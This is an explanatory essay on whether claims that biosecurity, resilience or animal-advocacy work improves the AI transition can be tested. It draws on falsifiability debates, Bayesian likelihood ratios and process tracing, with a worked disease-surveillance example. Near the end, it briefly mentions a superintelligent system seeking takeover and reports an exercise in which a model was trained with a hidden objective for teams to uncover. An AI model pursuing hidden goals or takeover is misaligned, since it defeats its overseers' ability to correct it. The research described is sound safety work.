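# Can claims that non-AI work improves the AI transition be tested?

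## What is claimed for non-AI work, and what a test would be

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. The AI transition is the period in which it arrives and institutions, economies and values adjust to it. Some people try to influence that period directly, by making AI systems safer or writing rules for them. Others do non-AI work, such as preparing for pandemics, trying to make governments more competent, campaigning for farmed animals or getting countries to cooperate. Many of them now make an AI-transition claim, which is that their work will also make the transition go better than it otherwise would. This may well be true of some kinds of work, but it is hard to find out which, and ideally we would know before the transition is over.

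Much of the argument takes place within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Its members often ask for a theory of change, which is a stated causal chain from an activity, through intermediate results, to the intended outcome. For example, a charity hands out bed nets, families sleep under them, fewer mosquitoes bite, and fewer children die of malaria. People can check each of these links. A claim that non-AI work improves the AI transition is also a theory of change, but its last links are harder to check because they lie in a period that has barely begun and will happen only once.

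It is also unclear what that period will look like. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition, describes it as a sequence of changes in which the early ones affect how well the world copes with the later ones. On one path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off a rapid "intelligence explosion", and extremely advanced systems arrive in a world much like today's. On another, AI first drives growth across the economy, makes some people enormously rich and others redundant, and leaves governments struggling to keep up. On a third, it first changes how people find information and make decisions. Non-AI work would matter differently on each path. A better civil service, for example, would have years of crises in which to help if economic growth comes first, but perhaps only a few weeks if the intelligence explosion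 does. A claim that non-AI work improves the transition is therefore incomplete if it doesn't specify a path.

### Where the claims come from

People usually make these claims in reply to an argument that AI has made other work pointless. In one version, a superintelligent AI that shares human goals may end malaria and factory farming by itself. In another, an AI that does not share them may kill everyone, and then nothing else will have mattered. In a third, AI will change the world so much that every present plan goes out of date, so it is best to save money and wait. The reasoning in each is that the value of the future depends on how the AI transition goes, so the only useful thing to do is to make it go well, and only direct work on AI does that.

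AI-transition claims contradict the last step. Someone can accept that the AI transition is a bottleneck and still think that disease surveillance or animal campaigns help determine its outcome.

Anecdotally, the argument has led staff of non-AI organisations to doubt their own projects. Some potential funders doubt them too, and organisations feel they must show either large results within a couple of years or a plan made for an AI future. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* argued that every cause should build transformative AI into its theory of change, and that projects that cannot survive such a future are unlikely to be the best use of resources. Some readers objected that clever people have often made bold predictions that failed, and that financial markets were not pricing in imminent transformation. Others agreed, including one who had asked several people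 in animal welfare why their standard campaigns would still work in such a future and had yet to hear a compelling answer. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* also urged a change of strategy, because approaches that made no sense five years ago might make sense now, and vice versa.

Lizka and West (2025) set the toughest standard in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, which they present as rough notes from about two days' work. They expect the world after the AI transition to be so strange that most present-day ways of influencing it will stop working. For example, McDonald's might not honour a pledge on cage-free eggs once human labour had lost its economic value, or might no longer exist. Unless advocates can give a specific reason why an effect would last, Lizka and West would discount its value after the transition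 to roughly zero. An existing estimate for one charity's campaigns in Poland gave corporate commitments a median of 37 years of relevance. An alternative curve that allowed for AI, which Lizka and West call oversimplified, cut that to nine years.

An organisation in this position has a motive to find a link to AI whether or not one exists. Sceptics have noticed this, and worry that people will carry on with their current work because AI doesn't make it useless, without asking whether something else would do far more good. They would also be surprised if the best causes in a world with imminent transformative AI closely resembled those in a world without it. Defenders reply that the overlap is no coincidence, because there are plausible mechanisms by which preparing for other catastrophes also prepares people for one caused by AI. This reply depends on those mechanisms, and the defenders grant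 that nobody has yet established them.

In October 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill proposed in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that the movement take on the whole transition to a society with AGI as a mission. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a human expert.) He saw some colleagues treating effective altruism as a legacy movement that AI safety would replace, while others wanted to return to global health and animals. He proposed expanding the movement's list of causes from five to sixteen. The old five were global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biological risk and "meta" work on the movement itself. The additions include the character of AI systems, their welfare and rights, AI-driven persuasion, coups that AI makes possible, the preservation of democracy and the governance of space.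 He suggested that perhaps 15% of members might work mainly outside the classic areas for now, and 30% or more later. He warned that the newer fields had few organisations able to take people in.

Little of this endorses the claim that non-AI work improves the AI transition. About seven of the eleven additions concern AI directly. Global health and factory farming keep their places, but MacAskill does not argue that bed nets or cage-free campaigns make the transition go better. His point about global development is instead that people in that field should be thinking about how to structure the transition so that the world's poor benefit. Preserving democracy is probably the closest thing on his list to non-AI work with a role in the transition itself.

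### Three kinds of claim

Capacity-building adds people, skills, money or institutions that somebody can use later on problems not yet specified. The usual example is biosecurity, where money pays for expertise, pathogen surveillance and frameworks for international cooperation. Proponents argue that these could be invaluable in an AI crisis, for instance if governments ever had to coordinate on AI as they do in a pandemic. A defensive version of the argument is that if a field closes down to wait for AI, its experts will leave, and nobody who knows the subject will remain after the AI transition.

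The biosecurity example combines two claims that need different tests. The first is that AI makes biosecurity's ordinary work more valuable. AI may make it easier to learn how to build a biological weapon, and if so, controls on who can buy the ingredients matter more because ignorance no longer holds attackers back. The second is that a disease-surveillance agency would also help with problems that have nothing to do with disease. Evidence that AI raises the threat from pathogens supports the first claim but has no bearing on the second.

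Capacity is also hard to measure. MacAskill, for example, wants effective altruism to cultivate its culture rather than merely enlarge it. He compares this to growing a plant, where a suite of metrics doesn't help much and it is better to look for problems and fix them. He may be right, but this leaves an outside funder with little to go on except the word of the people doing the work.

Claims about resilience, the ability of a society to absorb, recover from and adapt to a shock, are broader. Proponents argue that a healthier, wealthier and more united world will cope better with AI upheaval. For example, if a country's climate prospects or access to resources improve, it may become more prosperous and cooperative. Tensions between states may then ease, which would help when those states have to manage AI. Proponents rightly describe this chain as more speculative than the biosecurity example.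 The effect could weaken at any step or even reverse, since a more prosperous state can also afford a bigger AI programme of its own. A more optimistic version of the claim is that open government, energy infrastructure and ways of sharing wealth help society gain the benefits of AI. An investment that helps however AI turns out is attractive to funders, but its effect on the AI transition is hard to test.

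Norm-setting is work meant to establish values, rules or precedents that later decisions will follow. Animal advocacy is the example here. AI systems learn from what people write and from the standards that companies train them to meet, so a society that takes animals seriously might produce AI that does the same. Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare*, published in 2026, announced a team to work on this. The charity plans to supply good training data, such as well-sourced Wikipedia pages, and to build ethics benchmarks that companies might want to score well on. It also plans to press for animal welfare in AI regulation and to encourage companies to give their systems strong values instead of mere obedience. It thinks steering AI values "may be" the most important way to help animals in the future.

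Some of this, such as writing a benchmark for language models, is work on AI. The claim for ordinary advocacy is that a campaign aimed at shoppers or legislators will also affect AI models through the written record and public opinion. A benchmark might change a model's behaviour even if decades of leafleting have no effect on it.

Anima International spells out when the effort would matter. If AI remains a tool in human hands, the values of AI systems may hardly matter. If AI becomes a partner in human decisions and a few companies control the best systems, those values matter moderately. If AI takes over the decisions, everything depends on them. The charity also notes that freely available models typically match the best proprietary ones after about eight months, a gap that can be tracked. If such models come to suffice for most tasks, it says, everyone will be able to pick a model with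 the values they already hold. Lizka and West find some ways of shaping AI values very promising, but think that some could do harm and many would make basically no difference. Companies may train future systems by methods that have nothing in common with today's, or drop an animal-friendly rule to please customers. Competition may also matter more than anyone's values, as it does now on farms, where a farmer who cares about his animals still has to match his rivals' prices.

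The people who make the general case say firmly in their summary that work in other causes will often make essential contributions to the transition. They are equally firm that funders should judge each project separately rather than favor or reject a whole cause by default. They are more tentative about their examples. They say biosecurity capacity could help, openly treat the climate chain as speculative, and do not claim that any of these would be the most effective way to help. This is not dishonest, but a funder who reads only the summary will come away with a stronger claim than the examples support.

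### What would count as a test

People who ask whether such claims are testable may be asking whether anything could refute them, even in principle. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that by the end of the century, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, one of three things would have happened: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. None of them did. His prediction concerned the effects of a transformative technology, the atomic bomb, and it was clear enough to be proved wrong. The claim that "a healthier world will handle AI better" still lacks that clarity. If the transition goes badly, a defender can always say that it would have gone worse without the work, and nobody can observe that counterfactual. Critics therefore call AI-transition claims unfalsifiable.

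A funder usually asks the more practical question of whether evidence will arrive in time to change a reasonable estimate. Russell's prediction took half a century to fail, too late to help anyone deciding in 1951 what to do about the bomb. Evidence that arrives in time is nearly always indirect. It may be a proxy, something measurable now that stands in for an outcome nobody can measure yet. For example, the number of trained outbreak investigators might be a proxy for the help they would give in an emergency. Or it may be a leading indicator, an early event or measurement that should change one's estimate of a later outcome.

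How much an observation should change the estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a funder gives a 20% chance to the claim that a national pandemic agency will be of real help in an AI emergency unrelated to disease. The government then runs an exercise for such an emergency. Using invented numbers, the agency has a 60% chance of getting a leading part if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 3. If the agency gets a leading part, the funder's odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of about 43%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 11%. An annual report in which the agency mentions AI is much weaker evidence, because almost every agency will publish one. If the probability of such a report is 90% when the claim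 is true and 85% when it is false, reading it should move the funder from 20% to about 21%. Much of what organisations offer as evidence of their relevance to AI may be this weak.

Lizka and West set a different standard by asking for a concrete reason why an effect should persist. A good reason can raise one's estimate, but an advocate can supply one without exposing the claim to any observation that might count against it.

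The size of the effect is also hard to measure. Campaigners can count the hens that leave cages, but no one has a comparable measure of the difference those hens make to an AI system's values ten years later. Even people who defend non-AI work accept that a project, on AI or anything else, may make a good outcome only a fraction of a percentage point more likely. If a programme raised the chance of a good transition from 60% to 60.1%, the stakes could justify spending a great deal of money on it. But the transition happens only once, and a good outcome would be almost as probable without the programme as with it, a likelihood ratio of about 1.002. A good outcome would therefore be almost no evidence that the programme had worked. Any evidence about the size of the effect has to come from earlier in the causal chain.

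## The charge that such claims cannot be refuted

Most people who have called arguments of this sort unfalsifiable were criticizing longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to people who will live in the far future. They especially criticized strong longtermism, which holds that the best action is the one with the best effects a century or more from now. A claim about the AI transition is more modest. It concerns a period that may begin soon, and someone can accept it without having any opinion about people born in a million years. Some of the critics' arguments therefore don't apply to it, but others apply just as well.

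### Numbers that anyone can change

The 2020 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a working paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, assumed that at least a quadrillion (10¹⁵) people are still to come, in expectation. One way to reach that figure is to give humanity a 1% chance of lasting the billion years or so until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people in each century. The draft then supposed that $1 billion of grants could lower the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%. That would save ten billion lives in expectation, or 100,000 for every $10,000. Spending $10,000 on malaria nets would save about three.

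Vaden Masrani (2020), then a graduate student in machine learning, objected that the AI figure had no basis, whereas the malaria figure came from careful measurement. Expected value is probability multiplied by value, so a defender who must concede a lower probability can compensate by assuming a bigger future. Masrani argued that because no data limited either number, nothing could refute the conclusion. Ben Chugg, who had given Masrani comments on the essay, made the same argument that December. Suppose a critic convinces the donor that the grants are a hundred times less effective than the draft assumed. They still save 1,000 lives per $10,000, far more than the nets. If the critic keeps lowering the estimate until the nets look better, the defender can suggest that humanity may settle the galaxy, and add as many zeros as necessary. Chugg compared this to an astrologer predicting that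 you will face struggle.

Chugg also complained that if one person thinks AI safety work cuts the risk by 5% and another thinks the figure is 10⁻¹⁹ percent, nobody can tell which of them is right. This goes a little too far, because people's track records on other questions are some guide to whose judgement to trust. But someone who is reliable about one-in-ten chances may be unable to tell one in a million from one in a billion.

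Whether a better civil service would improve the AI transition doesn't depend on how many people will ever live. That number matters only when an advocate argues that the work deserves money because even a tiny improvement in the odds would be enormously valuable. A funder can counter this argument by comparing projects with one another. If a pandemic agency and an AI safety group would both act by making a good transition more likely, the value of a good transition multiplies both estimates and doesn't change which ranks higher. The comparison then depends on how much each project changes the odds per dollar. Those figures are still guesses, and an advocate can still nudge them, so part of the objection remains.

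### Popper and future knowledge

Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* (2021), added an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can use scientific methods to predict what people will come to know, because we cannot know today what we will learn only tomorrow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, that there can be no science of history to match theoretical physics, and that those who had tried to build one, including Marxists, had misunderstood what social science can do.

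The AI transition looks like a prime example, since it will depend heavily on things nobody knows yet. Masrani had already pointed out that a person in the year 1200 could not have given even a low probability to the invention of the internet, because they had no way to think of it. Someone who argues today that disease-surveillance staff will be useful in an AI crisis may be in a similar position, because the crisis may require skills nobody has thought of yet.

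Popper allowed, however, that people can test a social theory by predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. Most claims about the AI transition can take this form. For example, one can predict that if transformative AI first causes mass unemployment, a country with a competent civil service will get support to people sooner than a similar country without one. Making this prediction doesn't require forecasting the arrival of transformative AI.

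Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, similarly argued that predicting the climate and predicting AI differ only in degree. Masrani replied that climate projections use physical laws that hold everywhere and always, whereas predictions about AI extend trends, and trends stop. *The Population Bomb*, for example, forecast famines in the 1970s on the assumption that population would keep growing and technology would not keep up.

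But physics is only part of a climate projection. Warming also depends on future emissions, which depend on inventions and elections, so climatologists make each projection conditional on a particular emissions path. Advocates of non-AI work can make their claims conditional in the same way, but no known law connects the competence of a civil service with its handling of AI as the greenhouse effect connects carbon dioxide with warming. Popper's argument is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of the transition. It doesn't rule out conditional claims, though the theories behind them have passed few tests.

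Masrani's first essay also made a more drastic argument, that probabilities over all possible futures are undefined. If that were right, every likelihood ratio in this debate would be meaningless. There are infinitely many possible futures, he argued, since in one somebody shouts "one", in another "two", and so on. In an infinite set, proportions depend on the order of counting. If black and white balls alternate forever, half of them seem to be black, but if you rearrange the same balls so that two black ones come before each white one, two thirds seem to be black.

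Owen Cotton-Barratt and Max Daniel replied in the comments on Masrani's Effective Altruism Forum post of the essay, *A case against strong longtermism*. Both thought the argument proved too much. By the same reasoning, Daniel could not estimate how many guests would come to his Christmas party, because his housemate might walk in and shout any number. In practice he would ignore the shouting and count guests. He said it was fair to ask whether anyone can estimate the things that matter about a distant future, but that this was an empirical question. This reply succeeds, so people can keep using probabilities in the rest of the debate.

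### Feedback that arrives too late

Other critics accept probabilities but worry that nobody finds out in time whether the work succeeded. Eevee (2023) asked the forum *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, and a user named CEvans gave what seemed the obvious answer, that such work has no concrete feedback loops.

Feedback matters because sensible ideas often fail. For example, it seemed likely that many girls in poor rural areas were missing school because of their periods and that free sanitary products would bring them back, but at least one study found no effect on attendance. Masrani treats this as an ordinary scientific success, since a trial showed that a plausible theory was wrong. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, a later essay by a different critic that shares the title of Masrani's, adds that people who get such results can drop what fails and improve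 what works, so their gains compound. This critic accepts Bayesian reasoning and wants to reduce existential risk, so the complaint doesn't depend on Popper.

Jeff Kaufman, who works on the early detection of pandemics, replied to CEvans that averting human extinction provides no feedback, but the intermediate steps do. Long before the next pandemic, his team can run experiments to find out how much of a virus should turn up in sequencing data when a given share of people have it, and whether their methods would rediscover a known pathogen without using any information specific to it.

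CEvans accepted this but doubted that the answers would settle much. To judge whether better sequencing makes the world safer, one also has to know how likely the next catastrophic pandemic is to come from a known pathogen, whether somebody else would have spotted it anyway, and how much an early warning would reduce the risk. A claim about the AI transition adds at least one more step, from readiness for pandemics to readiness for AI, and that is the step in dispute. Kaufman's reply shows that the early steps can be tested, which the critics had dismissed too quickly, but it does not make the later ones any easier to test.

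The complaint about distance has also lost force because AI has moved so fast. In 2021 Masrani gave "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. Dylan Matthews (2026) admits to a similar mistake in *The AI people have been right a lot*. As a journalist in 2015, he feared that speculation about AI was distracting effective altruists from the world's poorest people. He now works for a funder that supports AI safety, and calls it extremely obvious that he was wrong. By 2026 a defender of MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers, wrote under *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that the median estimate put AGI only a few years away.

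If so, most people who make AI-transition claims today will live to see how the transition goes. But they may not have time to learn much before it starts. Another participant in the MATS discussion thought it might take three to five years after a course to measure its effect on people's careers. There will also be only one transition, however soon it comes.

### One history and no control group

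The outcome of the transition provides almost no evidence of whether a programme raised the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, as in the earlier example, and only slightly more if the gain is twenty times as large. Suppose an observer gives even odds that a programme raises the chance of a good transition from 50% to 52%, which would be an enormous achievement, rather than having no effect. A good transition has a probability of 52% if the programme works and 50% if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.52/0.50, or 1.04. If the transition goes well, the observer's odds therefore go from 1:1 to 1.04:1, which is a probability of about 51%. If it goes badly, the ratio is 0.48/0.50, or 0.96, and the probability falls to about 49%.

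Medical researchers deal with small effects by recruiting more patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 52% at the usual significance level, they would need nearly 10,000 people on the drug and as many on the placebo. An equivalent test of the programme would take nearly 20,000 AI transitions, but as a commenter on Masrani's post remarked, "we only run the future once".

Even this calculation is too favourable, because it assumes that the observer knows what the chances were without the programme. Suppose instead that the transition may be easy, with an 80% chance of going well, or hard, with a 20% chance, and that the observer thinks these equally likely. The programme, if it works, adds two percentage points in either case. A good outcome then raises the probability that the transition was easy from 50% to about 79%, but it still raises confidence in the programme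 only to 51%, so the observer learns almost nothing about whether the programme helped.

Defenders can fairly answer that no claim about probabilities is strictly refutable. A fair coin can come up heads a hundred times in a row, so Popper proposed that scientists should treat sufficiently improbable results as if the theory had forbidden them. Similarly, one smoker who lives to 95 doesn't refute the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. But epidemiologists could compare thousands of smokers with thousands of non-smokers, and if the two groups had been equally healthy, that would have been strong evidence against the claim. So defenders can reasonably reject the demand for one decisive refutation, but testing a claim about probabilities this way requires many cases, and the AI transition will happen only once.

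A very large effect would be detectable even from a single history. If a programme raised the chance of a good transition from 10% to 90%, a good outcome would have a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of that effect, enough to raise its probability from 50% to 90%. Advocates of non-AI work do not claim effects anywhere near this large.

### Explaining either outcome

An advocate might credit the work for a good transition but say that a bad one would have been worse without it. Counting success as support and failure as neutral is a mistake in arithmetic, which is a different problem from weak evidence and easier to fix. In the example above, if a good transition would raise someone's confidence from 50% to 51%, a bad one must lower it to 49%. Sceptics can make the same mistake if they say after a good transition that it would have gone well anyway, but after a bad one that the work was useless.

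A more respectable way to explain a failed prediction is to blame an assumption other than the hypothesis being tested. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, pointed out more than a century ago that scientists never test a hypothesis alone. They test it together with auxiliary assumptions about their instruments and the surrounding conditions, and when a prediction fails, logic alone doesn't determine which part to give up. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. They kept the theory, gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 found Neptune close to where their calculations had put it. When Mercury strayed as well, they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and eventually Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's and explained the orbit.

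If a well-funded pandemic agency proves useless in an AI emergency, its supporters may reasonably ask whether the whole idea was wrong or whether, say, ministers had never given the agency the legal power to act. But Neptune was a good excuse because astronomers could look for it. Popper accepted a new auxiliary assumption if it opened the theory to further tests, and rejected one that only protected the theory from failure. The excuse about legal powers can pass because it implies that agencies with such powers did better in other countries, which people can check. "It would have been worse without us" fails unless the speaker can name something we should expect to observe if it is true. Duhem's point allows advocates to keep their claim after one bad result, provided that their explanation of the result could also turn out to be wrong.

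Advocates can make their claims easier to test by writing down their assumptions and measures of success before the results come in. Even people who work on AI itself don't commonly do this. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit by an evaluation specialist new to the field, covered 17 programmes that bring people into AI safety. None had published its outcome measures before a cohort began.

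### Whether direct work on AI does any better

The same audit estimates that at least $70 million has gone into such programmes. None of the 17 has published a comparison group, although they reject most applicants and could find out what happened to those who nearly got in. Those that discuss the counterfactual only ask participants what they would have done otherwise. In the MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. The audit suggests that most people this keen would probably have entered the field anyway.

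Estimates of the final effect are no firmer. In Eevee's thread Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at a fund for long-term projects, tried out two calculations in "microdooms". A microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A campaign for a law on the training of advanced AI came to 400, assuming a 4% chance of passing and a 1% reduction in risk if it passed. A year of research by an average MATS scholar came to 1.6, assuming that the field had done 3,000 person-years of work so far. Larsen had started with 1,000 person-years, which would have given 5, but decided that it seemed low. He added that a badly designed law might instead raise the risk by perhaps 5%, which would turn the 400 microdooms into minus 2,000. Larsen called these estimates terrible but thought them better than nothing. They are as easy to adjust as anything Chugg complained about.

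People can also tell stories in which direct work helps and stories in which it doesn't. In 80,000 Hours' 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the host Rob Wiblin asked Karnofsky, who works at the AI company Anthropic, whether the company's safety efforts would make any difference. Wiblin found it easy to tell stories in which they did and others in which more reckless companies cancelled them out. He noticed that he was saying the efforts might not work while Karnofsky was saying they might, and that both could be right.

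The comments on Matthews's essay face a similar problem. One sceptic granted that the AI safety community had been right about the importance of AI, but suspected that companies would have tried to understand their models anyway, because customers don't want a black box. Another commenter suggested that early safety advocates might have made matters worse by helping to start the race between AI companies. A third observed that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. The final test of technical safety work also cannot take place in advance. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* points out that a superintelligent system that wanted to take over, and could, would not give its designers a second attempt.

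Defenders of non-AI work are therefore right that a funder should not reject it for lacking evidence that direct AI work also lacks. But weak evidence for a research fellowship is no reason to believe that a pandemic agency will help with AI.

Direct work is also easier to test at the early links of its chain, because researchers can already experiment on AI systems. In an exercise discussed in the comments on Matthews's essay, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model from outside, failed. One commenter thought this was about as informative as killing cancer cells in a petri dish. Still, the question had a known answer, and each team could get it wrong. The nearest equivalent for a pandemic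 agency would be an exercise in which the emergency had nothing to do with disease.

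## Breaking a claim into predictions that can fail

An exercise about an emergency other than disease would test only one step in the argument for biosecurity. A hypothetical case can show the other steps. A foundation wants to pay for disease surveillance in ten neighbouring countries. Laboratories will look for new viruses in sewage, and each country will have a duty officer who can alert the other nine at any hour. The main purpose is to catch pandemics early, but the foundation's staff also believe that governments could use the network in an AI crisis, and that this would help the transition go well. Nobody could test that belief as it stands, because the staff haven't specified who would use the network, what for, or why that would help.

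To make the claim testable, the staff have to write out the theory of change until each link could fail on its own. This one has five links. First, the money has to produce a working network that would not otherwise exist. Second, the network has to outlast the grant. Third, officials have to be able and willing to use it for emergencies unrelated to disease. Fourth, they have to use it in an AI crisis, and what they learn has to change some government's decision. Fifth, that decision has to make the transition go better. The third link is easy to skip, although it is the one sceptics doubt most.

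For each link, the staff then write down what somebody should observe if the link holds, by when, and who will judge. They also name a rival explanation for a good result and the result they would accept as a failure. For a grant that starts in January 2027, the plan might look like this.

| Link | Prediction, deadline and judge | Rival explanation | What would count against it | When anyone can check |
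|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network works | By June 2028, eight countries detect harmless viral material that an outside laboratory has secretly added to their sewage, and alert the others within 72 hours | Governments would have built the network anyway after Covid | Fewer than eight succeed, or countries without a grant do equally well | Now |
| It outlasts the grant | By December 2028, an auditor finds that seven national budgets for 2029 pay for the laboratories and duty officers | Another donor is covering the cost | Fewer than seven do, or the money comes from another donor | Now |
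| Officials use it beyond disease | By December 2028, outside observers run an unannounced exercise about an AI system that is disrupting power grids, and officers in seven countries share information through the network within a day | The organisers hinted that they should | Officers in more than three countries wait for permission or use other channels | Now |
| It changes a decision in an AI crisis | Within a year of the crisis, a panel with access to government records finds a decision that changed because of a message on the network | The government had the same information from elsewhere | The panel finds no messages, or finds that every decision came before them | Only in a crisis |
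| The decision improves the transition | The transition goes better than it would have without that decision | It would have gone equally well anyway | Nothing that anyone could observe directly | Never |

An outsider tests the laboratories without warning, because their own reports would be poor evidence that the network works. The foundation should compare the funded countries with those that only just missed out on a grant. If it picked the ten best-run governments, they would probably do better than other countries even without the money. Finding out whether a network outlasts its grant would normally mean waiting five or ten years. Transformative AI may arrive sooner, so the staff look at the first budgets that could show a commitment.

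They also need to define an AI crisis, for example as an incident in which an AI system does serious damage in at least three countries and a head of government calls an emergency meeting. Without a definition, if such an incident occurs in 2030 and nobody uses the network, its supporters can say they meant a different kind of crisis.

### Agreeing on the terms first

All of this has to be recorded before the results come in. Some evaluators also assign probabilities in advance. Itad's *Bayesian confidence updating* describes how they set the two probabilities that make up the likelihood ratio for each kind of evidence before collecting any. Setting them in advance prevents evaluators from adjusting them later to suit the conclusion they hoped for. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017), in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, call a method of this kind "contribution tracing"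 and illustrate it with an evaluation of a campaign for universal health care in Ghana.

The foundation's staff might expect the network to pass the power-grid exercise 90% of the time if officials would use it beyond disease, and 30% of the time if they wouldn't. A sceptic should help set the 30% figure before the exercise. Officials may behave well because observers are watching, so the sceptic might put the chance of a pass at 60% even if officials wouldn't use the network beyond disease. In that case, a pass would raise an initial 60% estimate that they would use it to only 69%, and the foundation might prefer to design a harder exercise.

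A written target can also distort the work. If country managers know the foundation will count alerts, they will send more alerts. The best measures are ones managers can meet only by doing what the foundation wants. Detecting a secret sample comes closer to this than counting the staff who attended a course. A very detailed target can also tie managers to a plan they have discovered to be wrong. A reasonable compromise is to let them amend a prediction, with a date and a reason, at any time before they see the result.

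Not everyone thinks the numbers add much. *Updating Bayesian(s)* (2020) critically evaluates the strong claims political scientists have made for them, including that they permit causal inference when researchers revise their hypotheses as they go. Someone who distrusts the numbers can still write down what would count as a failure.

### How decisive a result is

Some results should change people's minds far more than others. Political scientists classify them in process tracing, a method for explaining a single event from evidence about the steps that led to it. They have used it to study wars and diplomatic crises, which, like the AI transition, have no control group. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four kinds of test adapted from Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. He illustrates them with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears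 and its trainer, John Straker, dies of a blow to the head.

A straw-in-the-wind test makes a hypothesis slightly more or less plausible. Straker had a bill for an expensive dress in his pocket, and his wife knew nothing about the dress. This suggests he might have needed money and planned to throw the race, but it doesn't prove it.

A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing doesn't prove it. One of Sherlock Holmes's suspects, Simpson, was carrying a heavy stick that could have been the murder weapon. If he hadn't been, Holmes could have more or less ruled him out, but carrying it didn't prove his guilt, because many innocent people carry heavy sticks.

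Passing a smoking-gun test supports a claim much more than failing it weakens the claim. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", somebody drugged the stable boy's curried mutton, which a maid had brought from Straker's house, so the plot must have begun in that household. If the boy had eaten something else, Straker might still have been guilty.

A doubly decisive test confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the others. Single tests of this kind are rare in social science, but several weaker tests together can sometimes lead to the same conclusion. In "Silver Blaze", for example, Holmes rules out the human suspects and then concludes, from fairly weak direct evidence, that the horse kicked Straker.

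The same clue can belong to different categories, depending on what the investigator already believes. Simpson's timidity clears him if the investigator believes that timid men never commit savage murders, but is only straw-in-the-wind evidence if the investigator believes they occasionally do. Collier therefore warns against applying the categories too rigidly.

Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, restate the tests as probabilities. In a hoop test, the evidence is very likely if the hypothesis is true, while in a smoking-gun test, the evidence is very unlikely if the hypothesis is false. The table below applies this to whether officials would use the network for anything other than disease, starting from a 60% chance that they would. All the probabilities are illustrative.

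| Test | Evidence | Chance of finding it if they would | Chance if they wouldn't | Estimate if found | Estimate if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Duty officers tell an interviewer that they would | 70% | 60% | 64% | 53% |
| Hoop | The law lets them share information that isn't about health | 95% | 50% | 74% | 13% |
| Smoking gun | Logs show that they did so, unprompted, during a recent cyberattack | 20% | 1% | 97% | 55% |
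| Doubly decisive | They do so in an exercise that they believe is a real emergency | 95% | 5% | 97% | 7% |

Interviews are weak evidence because, as Befani and Mayne point out, people with a stake in a project tend to speak well of it whether or not it works. A staged emergency would provide excellent evidence, but few governments would let anyone deceive their officials this way.

Befani and Mayne suggest using hoop tests first, since they can rule out an explanation fairly quickly. The foundation could inexpensively have a lawyer read the rules in ten countries. If most of those countries forbid duty officers to share anything except health data, there is no point in paying for an exercise until the rules change.

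### Multiplying the links

The staff now have to combine the five links. If the links are independent and each has a 60% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. This often surprises people, because each link is more likely than not to hold.

The power-grid exercise can change this figure. The staff's numbers give the network a 66% chance of passing (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3). That includes a 54% chance that the network passes and officials would use it beyond disease, so a pass raises the probability of that link to 0.54/0.66, or 82%. The network has a 34% chance of failing, which includes only a 6% chance that it fails and officials would use it beyond disease, so a failure lowers the link's probability to 0.06/0.34, or 18%. The other four links together still have a probability of 0.6⁴, or about 13%, so the probability of the whole chain rises to about 10.6% after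 a pass or falls to about 2.3% after a failure.

A pass raises the probability of the whole chain by about a third, whereas a failure cuts it by 70%. An early failure can cut it even more. If the laboratories detect none of the secret samples, nobody has a working network to use in an AI crisis, and the chance of helping in this way is close to zero however plausible the later links are.

Early successes can't do the opposite. If the foundation tested the three links it can check now, each with a test as good as the exercise, and all three passed, the probability of the whole chain would rise to about 20%. Even if those three links became certain, it would reach only 36%, because the last two would still be at 60% each. If an AI crisis then occurred and the panel proved that the network had changed a decision, the figure would rise to 60%. It would stay there unless somebody found indirect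 evidence, such as the results of similar decisions in other emergencies. Records might show that a minister shut down a data centre after a warning on the network, but investigators would have to guess what would have happened if the minister had left it running.

This arithmetic can also mislead, because a critic can make almost any claim look hopeless by dividing it into more links. Ten links at 60% each give only 0.6%. Each link should therefore be something that could fail by itself, and its probability should assume that all the earlier links have held. People find that assumption hard to make. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 2%, by giving him roughly a 50% chance at each of six stages. But if Trump got through the first few stages, that would suggest Silver had underestimated him, so Trump's chances at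 the later ones should have been much higher. Critics call this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

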